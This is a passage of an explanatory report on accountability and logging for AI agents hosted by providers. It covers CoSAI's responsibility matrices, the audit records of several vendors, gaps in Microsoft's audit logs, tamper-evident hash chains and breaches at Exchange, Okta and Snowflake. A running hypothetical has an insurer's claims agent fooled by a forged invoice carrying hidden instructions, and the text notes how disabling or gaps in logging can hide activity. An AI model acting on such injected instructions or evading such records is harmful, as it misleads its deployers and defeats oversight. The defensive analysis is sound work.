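| Messages between agents | The provider, if the agent works with others on its servers |
| Human overrides | The insurer, when a handler rules on a payment above €500 |
| Attempts to cross a boundary | The insurer for payments over the limit; the provider for blocked web requests |

A deployer with all six items on this list could reconstruct most incidents. But the list doesn't specify who must deliver the telemetry, who is entitled to receive it, or when it is due. The omission matters more because CoSAI expects organisations with highly autonomous agents to hold comprehensive action logs. The minimum evidence it tells them to obtain from an agentic provider is documentation of the agent's behaviour, documentation of the override mechanisms, and a SOC 2 Type II report, which is an outside audit of a company's controls. The insurer could collect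 all three and still lack the logs.

In a sample table of human interventions, CoSAI allows ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation and assigns the decision to an incident commander. For a violation inside the provider's sandbox, the insurer's staff could meet that target only if the provider sent them events or an alert almost immediately.

### Shared duties and autonomy levels

The one-party rule is the framework's most useful idea, but the framework's own tables often break it. In the five-layer table above, fourteen of the fifteen customer entries give the customer a part in a layer that the provider also manages. Eight of the fourteen are "shared" and six are "customer-owned". The evidence appendix also lists two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers.

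The "shared" entries do not necessarily break the rule, because CoSAI defines the word to mean that both parties have defined, complementary obligations. Amazon uses it in much the same way for security updates, but it gives each side a separate job, while many of the framework's shared entries leave readers to work out each side's job from general descriptions of roles. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, warns that collective involvement can become an "accountability vacuum" unless the shared duties are explicit. It recommends a matrix that names an owner for tasks such as incident response, user redress and regulatory notification.

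The rule becomes harder to apply as agents become more independent. CoSAI borrows a scale of six autonomy levels from self-driving cars and shifts accountability for the agent's behaviour as the level rises.

| Level | What people do | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no automation | Carry out the whole task | The user or organisation |
| L1, human-initiated | Start each action | The user or organisation |
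| L2, human-approved | Review and approve plans | The application developer |
| L3, human-supervised | Monitor actively | The application developer |
| L4, human-on-loop | Handle exceptions only | The application developer and the agentic provider |
| L5, full autonomy | Review afterwards | The application developer and the agentic provider |

There is a good reason for the shift, since a person who reads a summary the next day can't stop a bad action the way someone approving every action can, and so depends on the software. The shift also moves accountability towards providers, which is notable because a provider helped to write the document. The organisation still has to set the agent's boundaries and escalation policies, and at L5 it should ask for contract terms that cover the outcomes of the agent's decisions.

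The insurer's agent doesn't fit a single level. It pays small claims without approval, which resembles L4, but needs a handler's approval for payments above €500, which resembles L2. The insurer and its provider would therefore be jointly accountable for a wrong payment of €450, but the insurer, as application developer, would be solely accountable for one of €550. The organisation also classifies its own agent, so the insurer would be deciding whether its provider is jointly accountable, and the provider could well dispute that classification.

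Joint accountability at L4 and L5 is hard to reconcile with having exactly one accountable party. The framework's own method of breaking "agent behaviour" into smaller activities could resolve this. The provider could be accountable for recording every web request, and the insurer for checking whether payments match genuine claims. CoSAI does not divide agent behaviour this way at the highest levels, where deployers most need it.

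### Consequences and competing approaches

Even a perfect responsibility matrix would not determine what happens when a party fails to do its part. CoSAI leaves liability, enforcement and remedies to law, contracts and governance policy, and advises organisations to cover them in their vendor agreements. This limit is defensible for a voluntary document, but it leaves a small deployer dependent on the provider's standard terms. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, argued in September 2026 that a responsibility model for agents must also define who can stop an agent, who can prove what happened and who pays.

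*Delegation Rights* (2026), a study of property rights and investment incentives around AI agents, would instead hold the party best placed to prevent, monitor or limit a risk responsible for it, and hold agent providers responsible for failing to keep required logs. The provider would then be responsible for a missing record of the agent's web requests, and the insurer would probably be responsible for the missing daily limit. This principle follows the evidence better than a fixed table does, but it is easier to dispute after an incident because each company has a reason to say the other was better placed. The study's formal model also does not produce a unique liability rule.

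A consensus report from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 assigns logging duties to both agent developers and deployers. Under its auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during and after a run. Agent developers build the logging system, which should capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning. They also build an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers configure the logging for their own circumstances, protect the logs against tampering and use them for alerts. When several agents work together, the operator of the software that coordinates them (the orchestration layer) keeps the records consistent across companies.

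This is clearer than a single row for monitoring, because each party has a different job. The inspection interface also brings the division closer to a duty to deliver records. The division still fits full hosting imperfectly, because the insurer can't protect a log on the provider's servers against tampering by the provider. The principle also gives cloud platforms no logging task, although the report gives them tasks under several other principles. The report presents its findings as exploratory, so these may be early gaps rather than deliberate choices.

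### The case for settling ownership early

The best argument for these frameworks is that working without them is usually worse. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) describes a familiar sequence in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model's limitations. In its example, a financial firm's procurement agent commits the firm to terms it never authorised. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer for the limits on what the agent can agree to, and the firm for the business rules behind those limits. CoSAI argues that the parties should agree on this division before deployment, because settling it in a legal review afterwards is slow and expensive.

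Frameworks also give contracts a common vocabulary. A buyer comparing three providers can ask each the same question about the same task and more easily spot a vague answer. Under CoSAI's implementation plan, organisations look for unclear boundaries in the first 30 days, then add responsibility matrices to vendor contracts and rehearse incidents. A rehearsal could expose the telemetry problem with little effort. The insurer could pick one old claim, ask its provider for every web request the agent made, and see what arrived and how long it took.

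CoSAI predicts faster responses from vendors and fewer disputes, but it offers no measurements, and the framework is only about six months old. Minor versions can add components, and CoSAI's list of current work now includes a separate interest group on telemetry. A matrix for hosted agents could keep the existing format and add, for each record, who produces it, who receives it and how soon it must be delivered.

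## The records providers hand over, and where they fail

If a contract promises a deployer only "logs", the provider could fulfil it with a list of staff sign-ins. To find out why its agent made a wrong payment, the insurer needs details of the payment and the steps that led to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all supply many of those details, but their records differ in which products they cover, how long they are kept and whether the customer has to switch them on. In 2025, researchers also found two faults that left expected entries out of Microsoft's audit logs.

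### What an entry needs to contain

The table shows a fictional record of one payment by the insurer's agent, made after a forged invoice arrived in the claims mailbox.

| Field | Sample entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 12 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Matching the entry to bank and email records |
| Session and position | Session 20931, event 17 | Putting the agent's steps in order |
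| Agent identity | Household claims agent | Telling it apart from other agents that use the same accounts |
| Authorising user | Head of claims, under the standing rule for small payments | Finding whose authority the agent used |
| Model and configuration | Model release of 3 October; instructions version 12; payment rule version 3 | Finding which instructions and limits applied |
| Tool call | Pay claim 58114 on policy 4471: €450 to the account ending 0932 | Seeing exactly what the agent requested |
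| Result | Accepted, payment reference 77120 | Telling a completed payment from an attempt |
| Approval | None required below €500 | Finding whether a person reviewed the payment |
| Outbound destination | The insurer's payment system | Tracing where money or data went |

This entry adds the result, the configuration and the destination to CoSAI's list of agent telemetry. An investigator couldn't detect the forgery from any single entry and would have to use the session number to trace back from event 17 to the point where the agent read the invoice.

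The authorising user can be hard to identify. When a policyholder's email sets the agent to work, no employee starts the session, so the entry has to name whoever approved the standing rule. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes a similar case in Cowork, its agent for office work. A scheduled task belongs to an agent, and a separate field names the person who started the run, if Anthropic has a record of one. Even when the log names a user, that person may not have taken the action, because a process that Anthropic runs on a user's behalf can appear as the user's own action, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*.

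The records can also leave out parts of an agent's configuration. For sessions on users' machines, Anthropic's transcripts show which model produced each response, but they omit the tool definitions and replace the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, with a placeholder. A deployer can fill this gap by keeping dated copies of every version of its instructions and tool settings.

The position number matters because timestamps don't reliably show the order of events. In Cowork's cloud sessions, consecutive messages can share a timestamp or have timestamps slightly out of order, so Anthropic tells customers to preserve the order in which its system returns them. The timestamp is still needed to match the agent's actions to outside events, such as a bank transfer.

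Outbound destinations are probably the hardest field to fill. If the agent opens a web page with a browsing tool, the tool call contains the address. But if it runs a program that contacts a website, the tool call may contain only the command that started the program. A complete list of destinations would then require a network log from the sandbox, which only the provider can produce under full hosting.

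### What the products deliver

If the insurer ran its agent on Claude Managed Agents, it could not get the agent's conversations through Anthropic's Compliance API, which customers' security and legal teams use to fetch records. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, customers of Claude Enterprise, a subscription for a company's staff, can fetch chats, files and session transcripts. Customers of the Claude Platform, where developers build agents, can fetch only an activity feed of events such as new API keys, changed settings and file downloads.

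The insurer would find the conversations in the separate event history for Managed Agents. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer that shows the model's thinking, each tool call with its inputs and result, and any changes to the agent's memory. Customers can download the events. Only developers and administrators can open the viewer, so the insurer's fraud investigators would need one of those roles or a colleague's help. Anthropic's *Stream Events* adds that each approval or refusal includes the ID of the tool call it concerns. Together these records could fill most of the sample entry.

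Running an agent on the provider's servers can leave its sessions out of the compliance record. The Compliance API returns transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it runs on an employee's computer under an Enterprise account. It does not return them when Claude Code runs in a cloud session, or when the customer reaches it through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The API does cover Cowork sessions, both on the employee's computer and in the cloud. A business therefore has to check whether the API covers each product and each way of running it.

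Anthropic captures activity events and transcripts from users' machines only while the customer's Compliance API is on, and it cannot fill gaps later. It therefore tells customers to turn the API on before staff get access. On a standalone developer account, an administrator can also turn the API off. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* states that the feed records this change and who made it, but not most later activity. An intruder with administrator rights could therefore hide most subsequent events, but not the fact that the API was turned off.

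OpenAI also keeps separate records for staff tools and developers' agents. Its Compliance Logs Platform covers ChatGPT workspaces on the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI announced the platform in a December 2025 update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), promising log files that arrive within minutes and do not change after publication. *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, a guide from the data-transfer company Fivetran, lists separate logs for conversations, custom agents, connected apps and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days and advises customers who need them longer to download them continuously.

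OpenAI provides traces for agents that developers build on its Agents API. *Tracing* describes a trace as a record of the steps in one turn, the agent's cycle of work on a message. It includes model inputs and outputs, tool calls, results and errors. Tracing is on by default, but OpenAI has to enable export for the customer's organisation, and exporting existing traces doesn't set up delivery of future ones. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* warns that the API does not indicate whether it has cut short a command's output, so an investigator could mistake a partial output for a complete one.

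Audit entries in Microsoft's Purview, a portal for compliance teams, can identify the user, the agent and its version, the model, and the files or emails that Copilot opened. They contain message IDs but not the messages, so an investigator has to find the text elsewhere. Microsoft records use of its own AI applications automatically if the customer has auditing enabled. For other companies' applications, the customer has to turn on a service that charges by the number of records. Such charges can affect who discovers an incident. In 2023, some Microsoft customers found that evidence of an intrusion was available only in a paid logging tier.

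OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending telemetry between systems, lets the provider send events to the deployer's monitoring system as they happen. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes events for tool calls, errors and approval decisions, each tagged with the ID of the prompt that led to it. Anthropic exports nothing until an administrator supplies a destination. Even then, current versions leave out prompt text, responses and tool inputs unless the customer changes a setting on its staff's devices. That setting doesn't affect scheduled tasks in the cloud, which send only metadata, such as the tool's name and whether the call succeeded. Anthropic also has a beta OpenTelemetry export for its developer platform.

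A deployer can't solve these problems just by buying another monitoring tool. Raindrop and LangChain both offer tools for tracing Managed Agents, but these depend on the events Anthropic provides. Raindrop acknowledges that its wrapper doesn't record individual model requests, because they happen inside Anthropic's system. LangChain's tool covers the main agent's session but not its subagents.

According to *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), Amazon Bedrock provides logs of model calls, reasoning traces for agents, and a monitoring service for agents hosted on AgentCore. The logs of model calls can include prompts and responses, but the customer has to turn logging on and choose where in its own AWS account to store the logs. It therefore also decides how long to keep them.

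The table compares the other records as of December 2026.

| Record | Content | Delay | Retention | Plan | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Compliance Logs Platform | ChatGPT conversations, custom agents, apps, Codex | Minutes | 30 days | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Customer sets up downloads |
| OpenAI Agents API traces | Model inputs and outputs, tool calls, results | After each turn; live events are faster | Tracing guide sets no period | Agents API | Tracing on; export needs enabling |
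| Anthropic activity feed | Who did what, without prompts or responses | Usually under 1 minute | 6 years | Claude Enterprise, except public-sector organisations, and Claude Platform | Off |
| Anthropic session transcripts | Prompts, responses, tool calls and results from staff apps | Typically minutes for users' machines | Users' machines: 6 years unless the customer sets another period. Cloud: no default period | Claude Enterprise | Users' machines: captured only while the Compliance API is on |
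| Anthropic Managed Agents history | Full event history | Live | Until the customer deletes it | All API accounts, in beta | On |
| Anthropic Cowork OpenTelemetry | Tool calls, approvals and errors; text is optional | Live | Customer decides | Team and Enterprise | Off |
| Microsoft Purview | User, agent, model, files opened, message IDs | Up to about 24 hours | 180 days for non-Microsoft AI apps | Audit (Standard); extra charge for non-Microsoft apps | On for Microsoft apps if auditing is enabled |

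Retention periods apply only to data the provider captured. By default, Anthropic's session transcripts cut each tool input and each piece of text in a tool result to 10,000 bytes, though customers can request a limit of up to about a million bytes. The transcripts omit images and PDFs. If a claims handler used Cowork to read a forged PDF invoice, the transcript could show that the agent opened the file but not what the page looked like. The insurer would need the original email attachment to see that.

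### Harm discovered on day 45

Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment and the insurer discovers it 45 days later, when the real policyholder complains. The insurer's access to the record depends on how long the provider keeps its logs and whether the insurer was already exporting them.

| Export | 30-day retention | 180-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lost 15 days before the complaint | Available for another 135 days |
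| Starts on day 45 | Lost; the export recovers only the last 30 days | Recoverable |
| Continuous since before day 0 | In the insurer's archive | In the insurer's archive and at the provider |

A run of fraudulent claims is worse, because the evidence disappears gradually. If the agent made twenty wrong payments of €450, one a day from day 1 to day 20, a service that keeps records for 30 days would have deleted the first fifteen by day 45. The insurer could then examine records for only €2,250 of its €9,000 loss, and the remaining five would be deleted one a day until day 50. The earliest records are probably the most useful, since they could show how the attacker first got a false invoice past the agent.

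Continuous export solves this problem only while it works. If the export program stops and nobody notices, a service that keeps records for 30 days starts deleting uncopied ones 30 days later. With 180-day retention, the insurer has six months to find and repair the fault before it loses any records. A long retention period is therefore useful even to a deployer that keeps its own archive.

Exports can also miss records because of timing. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains that an activity may become available only after the customer has collected that hour's records. If each new request starts exactly where the previous one ended, the export will miss the late entry. Anthropic recommends either overlapping the requests by a few minutes and removing duplicates, or checking older periods again later.

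Even with a six-year default, the transcript may be gone by day 45. If a company sets a 30-day limit on staff conversations, that limit also applies to transcripts from users' machines. Shortening the period makes older transcripts unavailable immediately, and lengthening it later does not restore expired ones. In organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, these transcripts are kept for at most 30 days and cover only Cowork and Claude Code. A hospital that discovers harm on day 45 could therefore have less evidence than a retailer with the default settings.

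On Managed Agents, the insurer would face such a deadline only if it set one itself, for example by deleting finished sessions after 30 days to protect claimants' privacy. Before deleting sessions, it should export the relevant records and check whether the law sets a minimum retention period.

### Missing entries in Microsoft's logs

In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without leaving a reference to it in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault in August but did not plan to notify customers, according to Korman's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025).

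The lack of notice matters because companies rely on these logs to decide whether someone has seen confidential data. A security team that investigated a departing employee in June might have found no record of Copilot opening a customer list and closed the case. The August fix could not add the missing entry, and without a warning the team would have had no reason to reopen it.

The other fault affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of administrative event were missing from the log, covering changes to an agent's authentication and monitoring settings and the sharing and publication of agents. Microsoft's documentation listed all four as logged by default. The researchers found the gap by making the changes on a test agent, waiting 24 hours for the entries to arrive,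 and comparing the log with the documentation.

A missing record of an administrative change can be more serious than a missing conversation. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and turned off conversation logging, and the company would have had no audit entry for either change. For the insurer, a similar fault might hide an increase in the €500 payment limit, and every later payment could then appear in the log as within the rules.

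Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it within two weeks, rated it "Important" and fixed it by 5 October. All four events appeared when the researchers retested that month, but by 13 November two were missing again. Microsoft said in December that it was working on another fix, and by mid-January one of the two events was appearing some of the time. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog published its account eight days later and said the two events were still not being logged consistently.

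Datadog sells security-monitoring products, including detections for these events, so it benefits from public concern about logging gaps. But Microsoft confirmed the original fault and repaired it. The companies dispute only the later regression, where their tests produced different results. An intermittent fault could explain the difference, and a single successful test would miss such a fault.

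### Checking for gaps and alterations

Any deployer can use Datadog's method. Each month, the insurer could submit a harmless test claim and have the agent pay €1 to an account the insurer owns, open a page on the insurer's website and request a payment that a handler then refuses. The bank statement, the website's log and the handler's notes would be independent evidence of each action. If the provider's record left out any of them, the insurer would know about the gap before a real incident.

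Intermittent faults take repeated tests to find. If a service records each event independently with probability *p*, then *n* tests have a probability of 1 − *pⁿ* of revealing the fault. At *p* = 0.8, one test finds it 20% of the time, and ten tests find it about 89% of the time. The insurer should repeat the tests after every fix and product update, and save the results in case the provider can't reproduce the fault.

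Sequence numbers help the insurer detect gaps in records it did not create itself. If a session contains events 1 to 16 and then event 18, event 17 is missing. Similarly, each session event in GitHub's records includes the ID of the event before it. If an event in the middle disappears, the next one points to an ID that is not in the log. With either method, the recipient can't tell that the final event is missing unless it also knows the total count or the last ID.

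Anthropic's Compliance API doesn't return a total count or a checksum, a short code for detecting changes in data. Anthropic advises customers to note each export's start and end points and the number of records received, and to store a hash of each record. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and in practice it changes if the data changes even slightly. These steps can show whether a record has changed since the insurer received it, but not whether it was accurate or complete before then.

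A hash chain extends the protection to the order of the records. Each hash *hᵢ* depends on the current record *rᵢ* and the previous hash:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)*

*H* is the hash function. If someone altered the €450 in event 17, *h₁₇* would change, and so would every hash after it. But a provider that controls the whole log could alter the payment and recalculate the rest of the chain. To prevent this, the provider could send the insurer the final hash as soon as each session ends. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces only 32 bytes, so the insurer would need very little storage to keep the final hash of every session. A later copy of the log should produce the same final hash.

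A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the record. The provider signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A timestamp from an independent service can also show that the signed record existed by a certain date. This evidence would help if the insurer and the provider disagreed in court, but the holder of the private key could still sign a false record.

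Cloud providers do not yet offer this protection for individual agent runs, according to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, who surveyed the agent telemetry of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. None signed or hash-chained its record of each model call. Amazon's CloudTrail came closest, with signed summaries that customers can use to check logs of calls to Amazon's services, but these do not protect an agent's prompts and responses. OpenAI describes its compliance logs as immutable, but without a signature or an independently stored hash, customers cannot verify this themselves.

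Seyedkazemi Ardebili developed NovaFabric, an experimental system intended to fill this gap, and so has an interest in the survey's conclusion. The system combines signatures, independent timestamps and a hash-based log. In tests, it detected all three kinds of tampering and recorded every expected model call and MCP tool call, but it captured only 65% of all the kinds of evidence that the ten test scenarios called for. Signatures can't replace test actions because they protect only what the system recorded, and a signature would still be valid on a record missing about a third of the expected evidence.

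Providers can also change older records without dishonest intent. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic's activity feed no longer returns the names of files or artifacts, even for events recorded before that date. A customer that exported an upload event in August may have the file's name, but one that fetches the same event now has to look the name up by ID, which won't work if someone has deleted the file. The two copies would also have different hashes, which might lead someone comparing them to suspect tampering, so providers should announce such changes and keep earlier versions of the format available.

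Even an explicit gap can be ambiguous. When Anthropic's transcripts mark a message as "not captured", the company may have no copy, or it may have one that its data-handling policies prevent it from sharing through the API. The difference matters to an investigator because a formal request could still produce the message in the second case. Providers could label the two cases differently without revealing the content.

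### The risks of keeping everything

The detail that makes a session record useful to the insurer also makes it useful to a thief. A full record for a motor claim might contain a driver's medical report, bank details and home address, all copied from systems with their own access controls. Anthropic warns that its transcripts do not mask credentials or personal data. Exporting a transcript to a monitoring company creates another copy, subject to that company's security and retention rules.

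Leaving out message text reduces the risk but does not remove it. With text capture off, Anthropic's Cowork telemetry still includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders. An error message can also repeat part of the request that caused it. A folder name such as "disputed injury claims" could reveal something about the people whose files it holds, so deployers need to filter even a basic export.

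If the insurer masks the log by removing all bank account numbers, it can't tell whether two wrong payments went to the same account. Replacing each number with an ordinary hash offers little protection, because an attacker could hash every possible account number and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. It gives each account the same code every time, so investigators can still spot repeated payments to the same account.

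Access to the record also needs limits. A Compliance API key can carry the right to read content, delete it, or both, and deletions are immediate and permanent. A monitoring system therefore needs a read-only key, so that anyone who steals it cannot erase the evidence. Anthropic logs each use of the API, so the customer can see which key fetched the records and when.

A reasonable compromise would be for the insurer to keep the fields in the sample entry for several years, but delete the full text much sooner unless the session is under investigation. On day 45 it could still find the payment, the account and the rule that applied, even if the session text had been deleted. The forged invoice would probably still be in the claims mailbox. If the insurer had also kept a keyed hash of each attachment the agent read, it could confirm which invoice led to the payment without storing second copies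 of medical reports.

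## What software-as-a-service breaches show about who notices first

A detailed record helps only if someone reads it and realises that something is wrong. Hosted agents are too new for us to know who usually does this, but businesses have for years rented finished applications that run on a vendor's servers, known as software as a service. Four large breaches of such services between 2023 and 2025 are well documented, and in three of them the vendor learned of the intrusion from someone else.

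### Exchange Online, 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558 read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, investigated. It reported in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group had ties to the Chinese government and broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

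The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The intruders used it to forge tokens, the digital passes that show a user has already signed in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, the forged tokens also opened business and government mailboxes. Better passwords would not have protected customers, because the intruders didn't need a password.

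The State Department noticed first. On 15 June its security team saw unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day a custom alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens items in a mailbox. The department's analysts had worked out which applications normally read its mail, so they could spot any others. The activity could have been innocent, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

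State had this log because it paid for a premium licence, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought. In *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI wrote that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. But the licence alone would not have been enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. State's analysts, however, had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access.

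Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or infected devices, and took until 26 June to discover the forged tokens. But only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Once it had revoked the key, any further attempt to use the key had to come from the intruders, which helped Microsoft trace their activity across its customers. With hosted agents, the insurer might likewise be the first to realise that a forged invoice had fooled its agent, but only the provider could search other deployers' sessions for the same hidden instructions.

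Victims without the premium licence struggled to find out what had happened to them. Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the breach on 23 June and initially reported that the intruders had entered on 21 June. Later logs showed that they had been there since 6 June. Microsoft turned on the detailed log for Commerce, but it had never collected the entries for earlier activity. The parts of other logs it shared were too incomplete for Commerce to assess the damage fully. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims also lacked the detailed log.

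Microsoft also lacked records about its own systems and could not establish how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a software crash. It soon realised it had no evidence of a crash file containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The board objected that customers had relied on this explanation when judging whether Microsoft's cloud was safe.

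### Warnings that looked like spam

Microsoft began notifying organisations around 19 June and individuals around 4 July. It used emails, text messages and pop-ups in an authenticator app, which some victims mistook for spam and ignored. Congressman Don Bacon received an email telling him to change his password and thought it looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link in the email, and learned only a month later, from the FBI, that someone had broken into his account. The FBI eventually decided to notify every account owner it had identified.

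Privacy rules caused a further delay. The intruders had entered the personal accounts of some government employees, but legal restrictions initially prevented Microsoft from telling their employers who they were. The company suggested that the government obtain a warrant.

The board recommended a distinctive warning for serious cases, similar to the "amber alerts" that phones display when a child goes missing. It also wanted cloud companies to check that victims had received their warnings, and to be open about what they did not yet know. A legal deadline for sending a notice does little good if the recipient deletes the notice. Warnings from a provider that hosts agents can also be missed if its only contact at the insurer is the developer who opened the account, so the insurer should register a monitored security address and ask the provider to send a test warning.

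### Should security logs cost extra?

The board noted that some cloud companies charged extra for detailed logging and concluded that this "should stop". It proposed a minimum standard under which cloud companies would log every access to a customer's business data, including their own. They would give customers the logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months by default.

Customers can't buy evidence after the event. Microsoft gave Commerce the detailed log as soon as it knew Commerce was a victim, but by then it was too late to record the most useful entries. Customers also have to decide whether to pay before they know if they will need the log, and the benefits often go to others. The log State paid for led to the discovery of the intrusion at 21 other organisations, none of which had contributed to its cost. If each customer considers only its own benefit, too few will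 buy the log. State had also, in effect, paid Microsoft extra for the means to discover a weakness that was Microsoft's fault.

Storing and delivering free logs costs vendors money, and a vendor that can't charge for them separately will probably raise its basic price, even for customers who never open a log. The board accepted that many customers would still need additional analysis tools, possibly from other companies. Charging for analysis but not for logs seems reasonable, because a customer can buy analysis after a breach as long as the logs exist.

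Microsoft had begun to change its policy before the board reported. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, it promised standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no additional cost, starting in September 2023. It also raised the default retention period for these customers from 90 to 180 days, about the six months the board later recommended. Premium customers kept some advantages, such as longer retention and tools for judging the extent of a breach.

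In early 2024, after a six-month pilot, CISA announced that Microsoft would automatically turn on the expanded logs for every federal agency using its audit service, whatever licence the agency had. CISA believes technology companies should give customers good audit logs without extra charges or setup.

Agent products follow this principle unevenly. Some records are free and on by default, while others cost extra or have to be switched on. Under the board's standard, the insurer would also receive an entry whenever the provider's staff opened one of the insurer's sessions.

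### Okta, 2023

Okta runs systems that companies' staff use to sign in to their other applications. When a customer reports a fault, Okta may ask for a HAR file, a recording of what a browser sent to and received from a website. The file can contain a session token, which lets anyone who has it act as the signed-in user. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023), Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, reports that an intruder had access to such files from 28 September to 17 October 2023. The files came from 134 customers, and the intruder used tokens from them to take over sessions at five of those customers.

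The password-management company 1Password raised the alarm on 29 September. As Paganini recounts in *How did the Okta Support breach impact 1Password?* (2023), the first clue was an automatic email to a member of its IT team about a report listing the company's administrators. The intruder had requested the report, and the recipient knew the email was out of place. Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. According to Okta's support log, its engineer had opened 1Password's file only after the attack, which seemed to confirm that the leak was outside Okta.

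The log contained the evidence, but Okta's investigators concentrated on entries linked to support cases. The intruder had opened files from the system's general Files tab, which produced a different type of entry with a different record ID. Bradbury acknowledges that Okta missed the suspicious downloads for 14 days while actively investigating.

Another customer, the security company BeyondTrust, supplied the evidence that explained the breach. BeyondTrust (2023) reports that one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file on 2 October at Okta's request. Within 30 minutes, someone using a network address in Malaysia tried to access BeyondTrust's Okta account with the token from the file. BeyondTrust's monitoring software flagged a session with no matching sign-in. The intruder created a fake service account, but BeyondTrust disabled it before anyone could use it.

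BeyondTrust told Okta of its suspicions that day and the next day asked for Okta's security team to take over. On 11 October BeyondTrust requested the support system's logs, and two days later it received a set with several discrepancies. It also gave Okta the intruder's network address. Okta searched for that address, found the compromised service account on 16 October and disabled it the next day. Okta alerted its customers on 19 October, 20 days after 1Password's report and 17 days after BeyondTrust's.

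Late logs may have caused one more break-in. On 18 October Okta discovered that its records were missing the intruder's final hours in the support system. A day later it found more stolen files and cancelled the tokens in them. By then the intruder had used a token to enter the Okta account of Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (2023), Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues report that Cloudflare detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. The timing suggests that Cloudflare's token was in one of the files Okta had missed.

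Going by Okta's and Cloudflare's timelines, four of the five customers with hijacked sessions noticed before Okta warned them. They could see misuse of their own accounts, but only Okta could see who had opened files in its support system. If the intruder opened a customer's files but didn't use a token from them, that customer probably had nothing unusual in its logs.

Cloudflare's own knowledge of the attack was also incomplete. According to TechTarget, the company initially believed it had stopped the attack, but later disclosed that the intruder had gone on to reach a Cloudflare server running Atlassian software.

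Okta's estimate of the damage also grew. It first said the breach affected fewer than 1% of its more than 18,000 customers. On 29 November, KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported Okta's new finding that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all users of the support system. Many of them were administrators, who are valuable targets for phishing. Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) explains that Okta's initial investigation had missed some of the intruder's actions. A deployer told early in an investigation that it is unaffected should therefore keep its records in case the provider revises that finding.

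Okta added monitoring rules to the support system and let customers tie administrators' sessions to a network location, so that a stolen token would be less useful elsewhere. It later gave customers and partners a report by an outside forensic firm and changed how long the support system keeps data. None of these changes gave customers routine access to the support system's logs, so a customer in BeyondTrust's position would probably still have to ask for them.

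### Snowflake, 2024

Snowflake stores and analyses other companies' data. In April 2024 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, learned of stolen database records and traced them to a Snowflake customer. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Mandiant found more victims in May and told Snowflake, and that the two companies then began warning customers. Snowflake disclosed the campaign publicly on 30 May. Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024) reports that by 10 June Mandiant had notified about 165 organisations that their data might have been exposed.

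In the Snowflake-related thefts, the first evidence was the stolen data itself. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* lists Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and the retailer Advance Auto Parts among the companies involved, and reports that potentially hundreds of millions of people were affected. These people had no access to any logs and depended on the companies to tell them.

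Snowflake's customers could search their past sign-ins and database queries for free, but this did not prevent the thefts. The thieves signed in with real usernames and passwords, which malware had collected from infected computers, so in the logs they looked much like employees. A customer could have spotted an unfamiliar network address or an unusually large download, but only if it had been checking for them, as the State Department did with its email.

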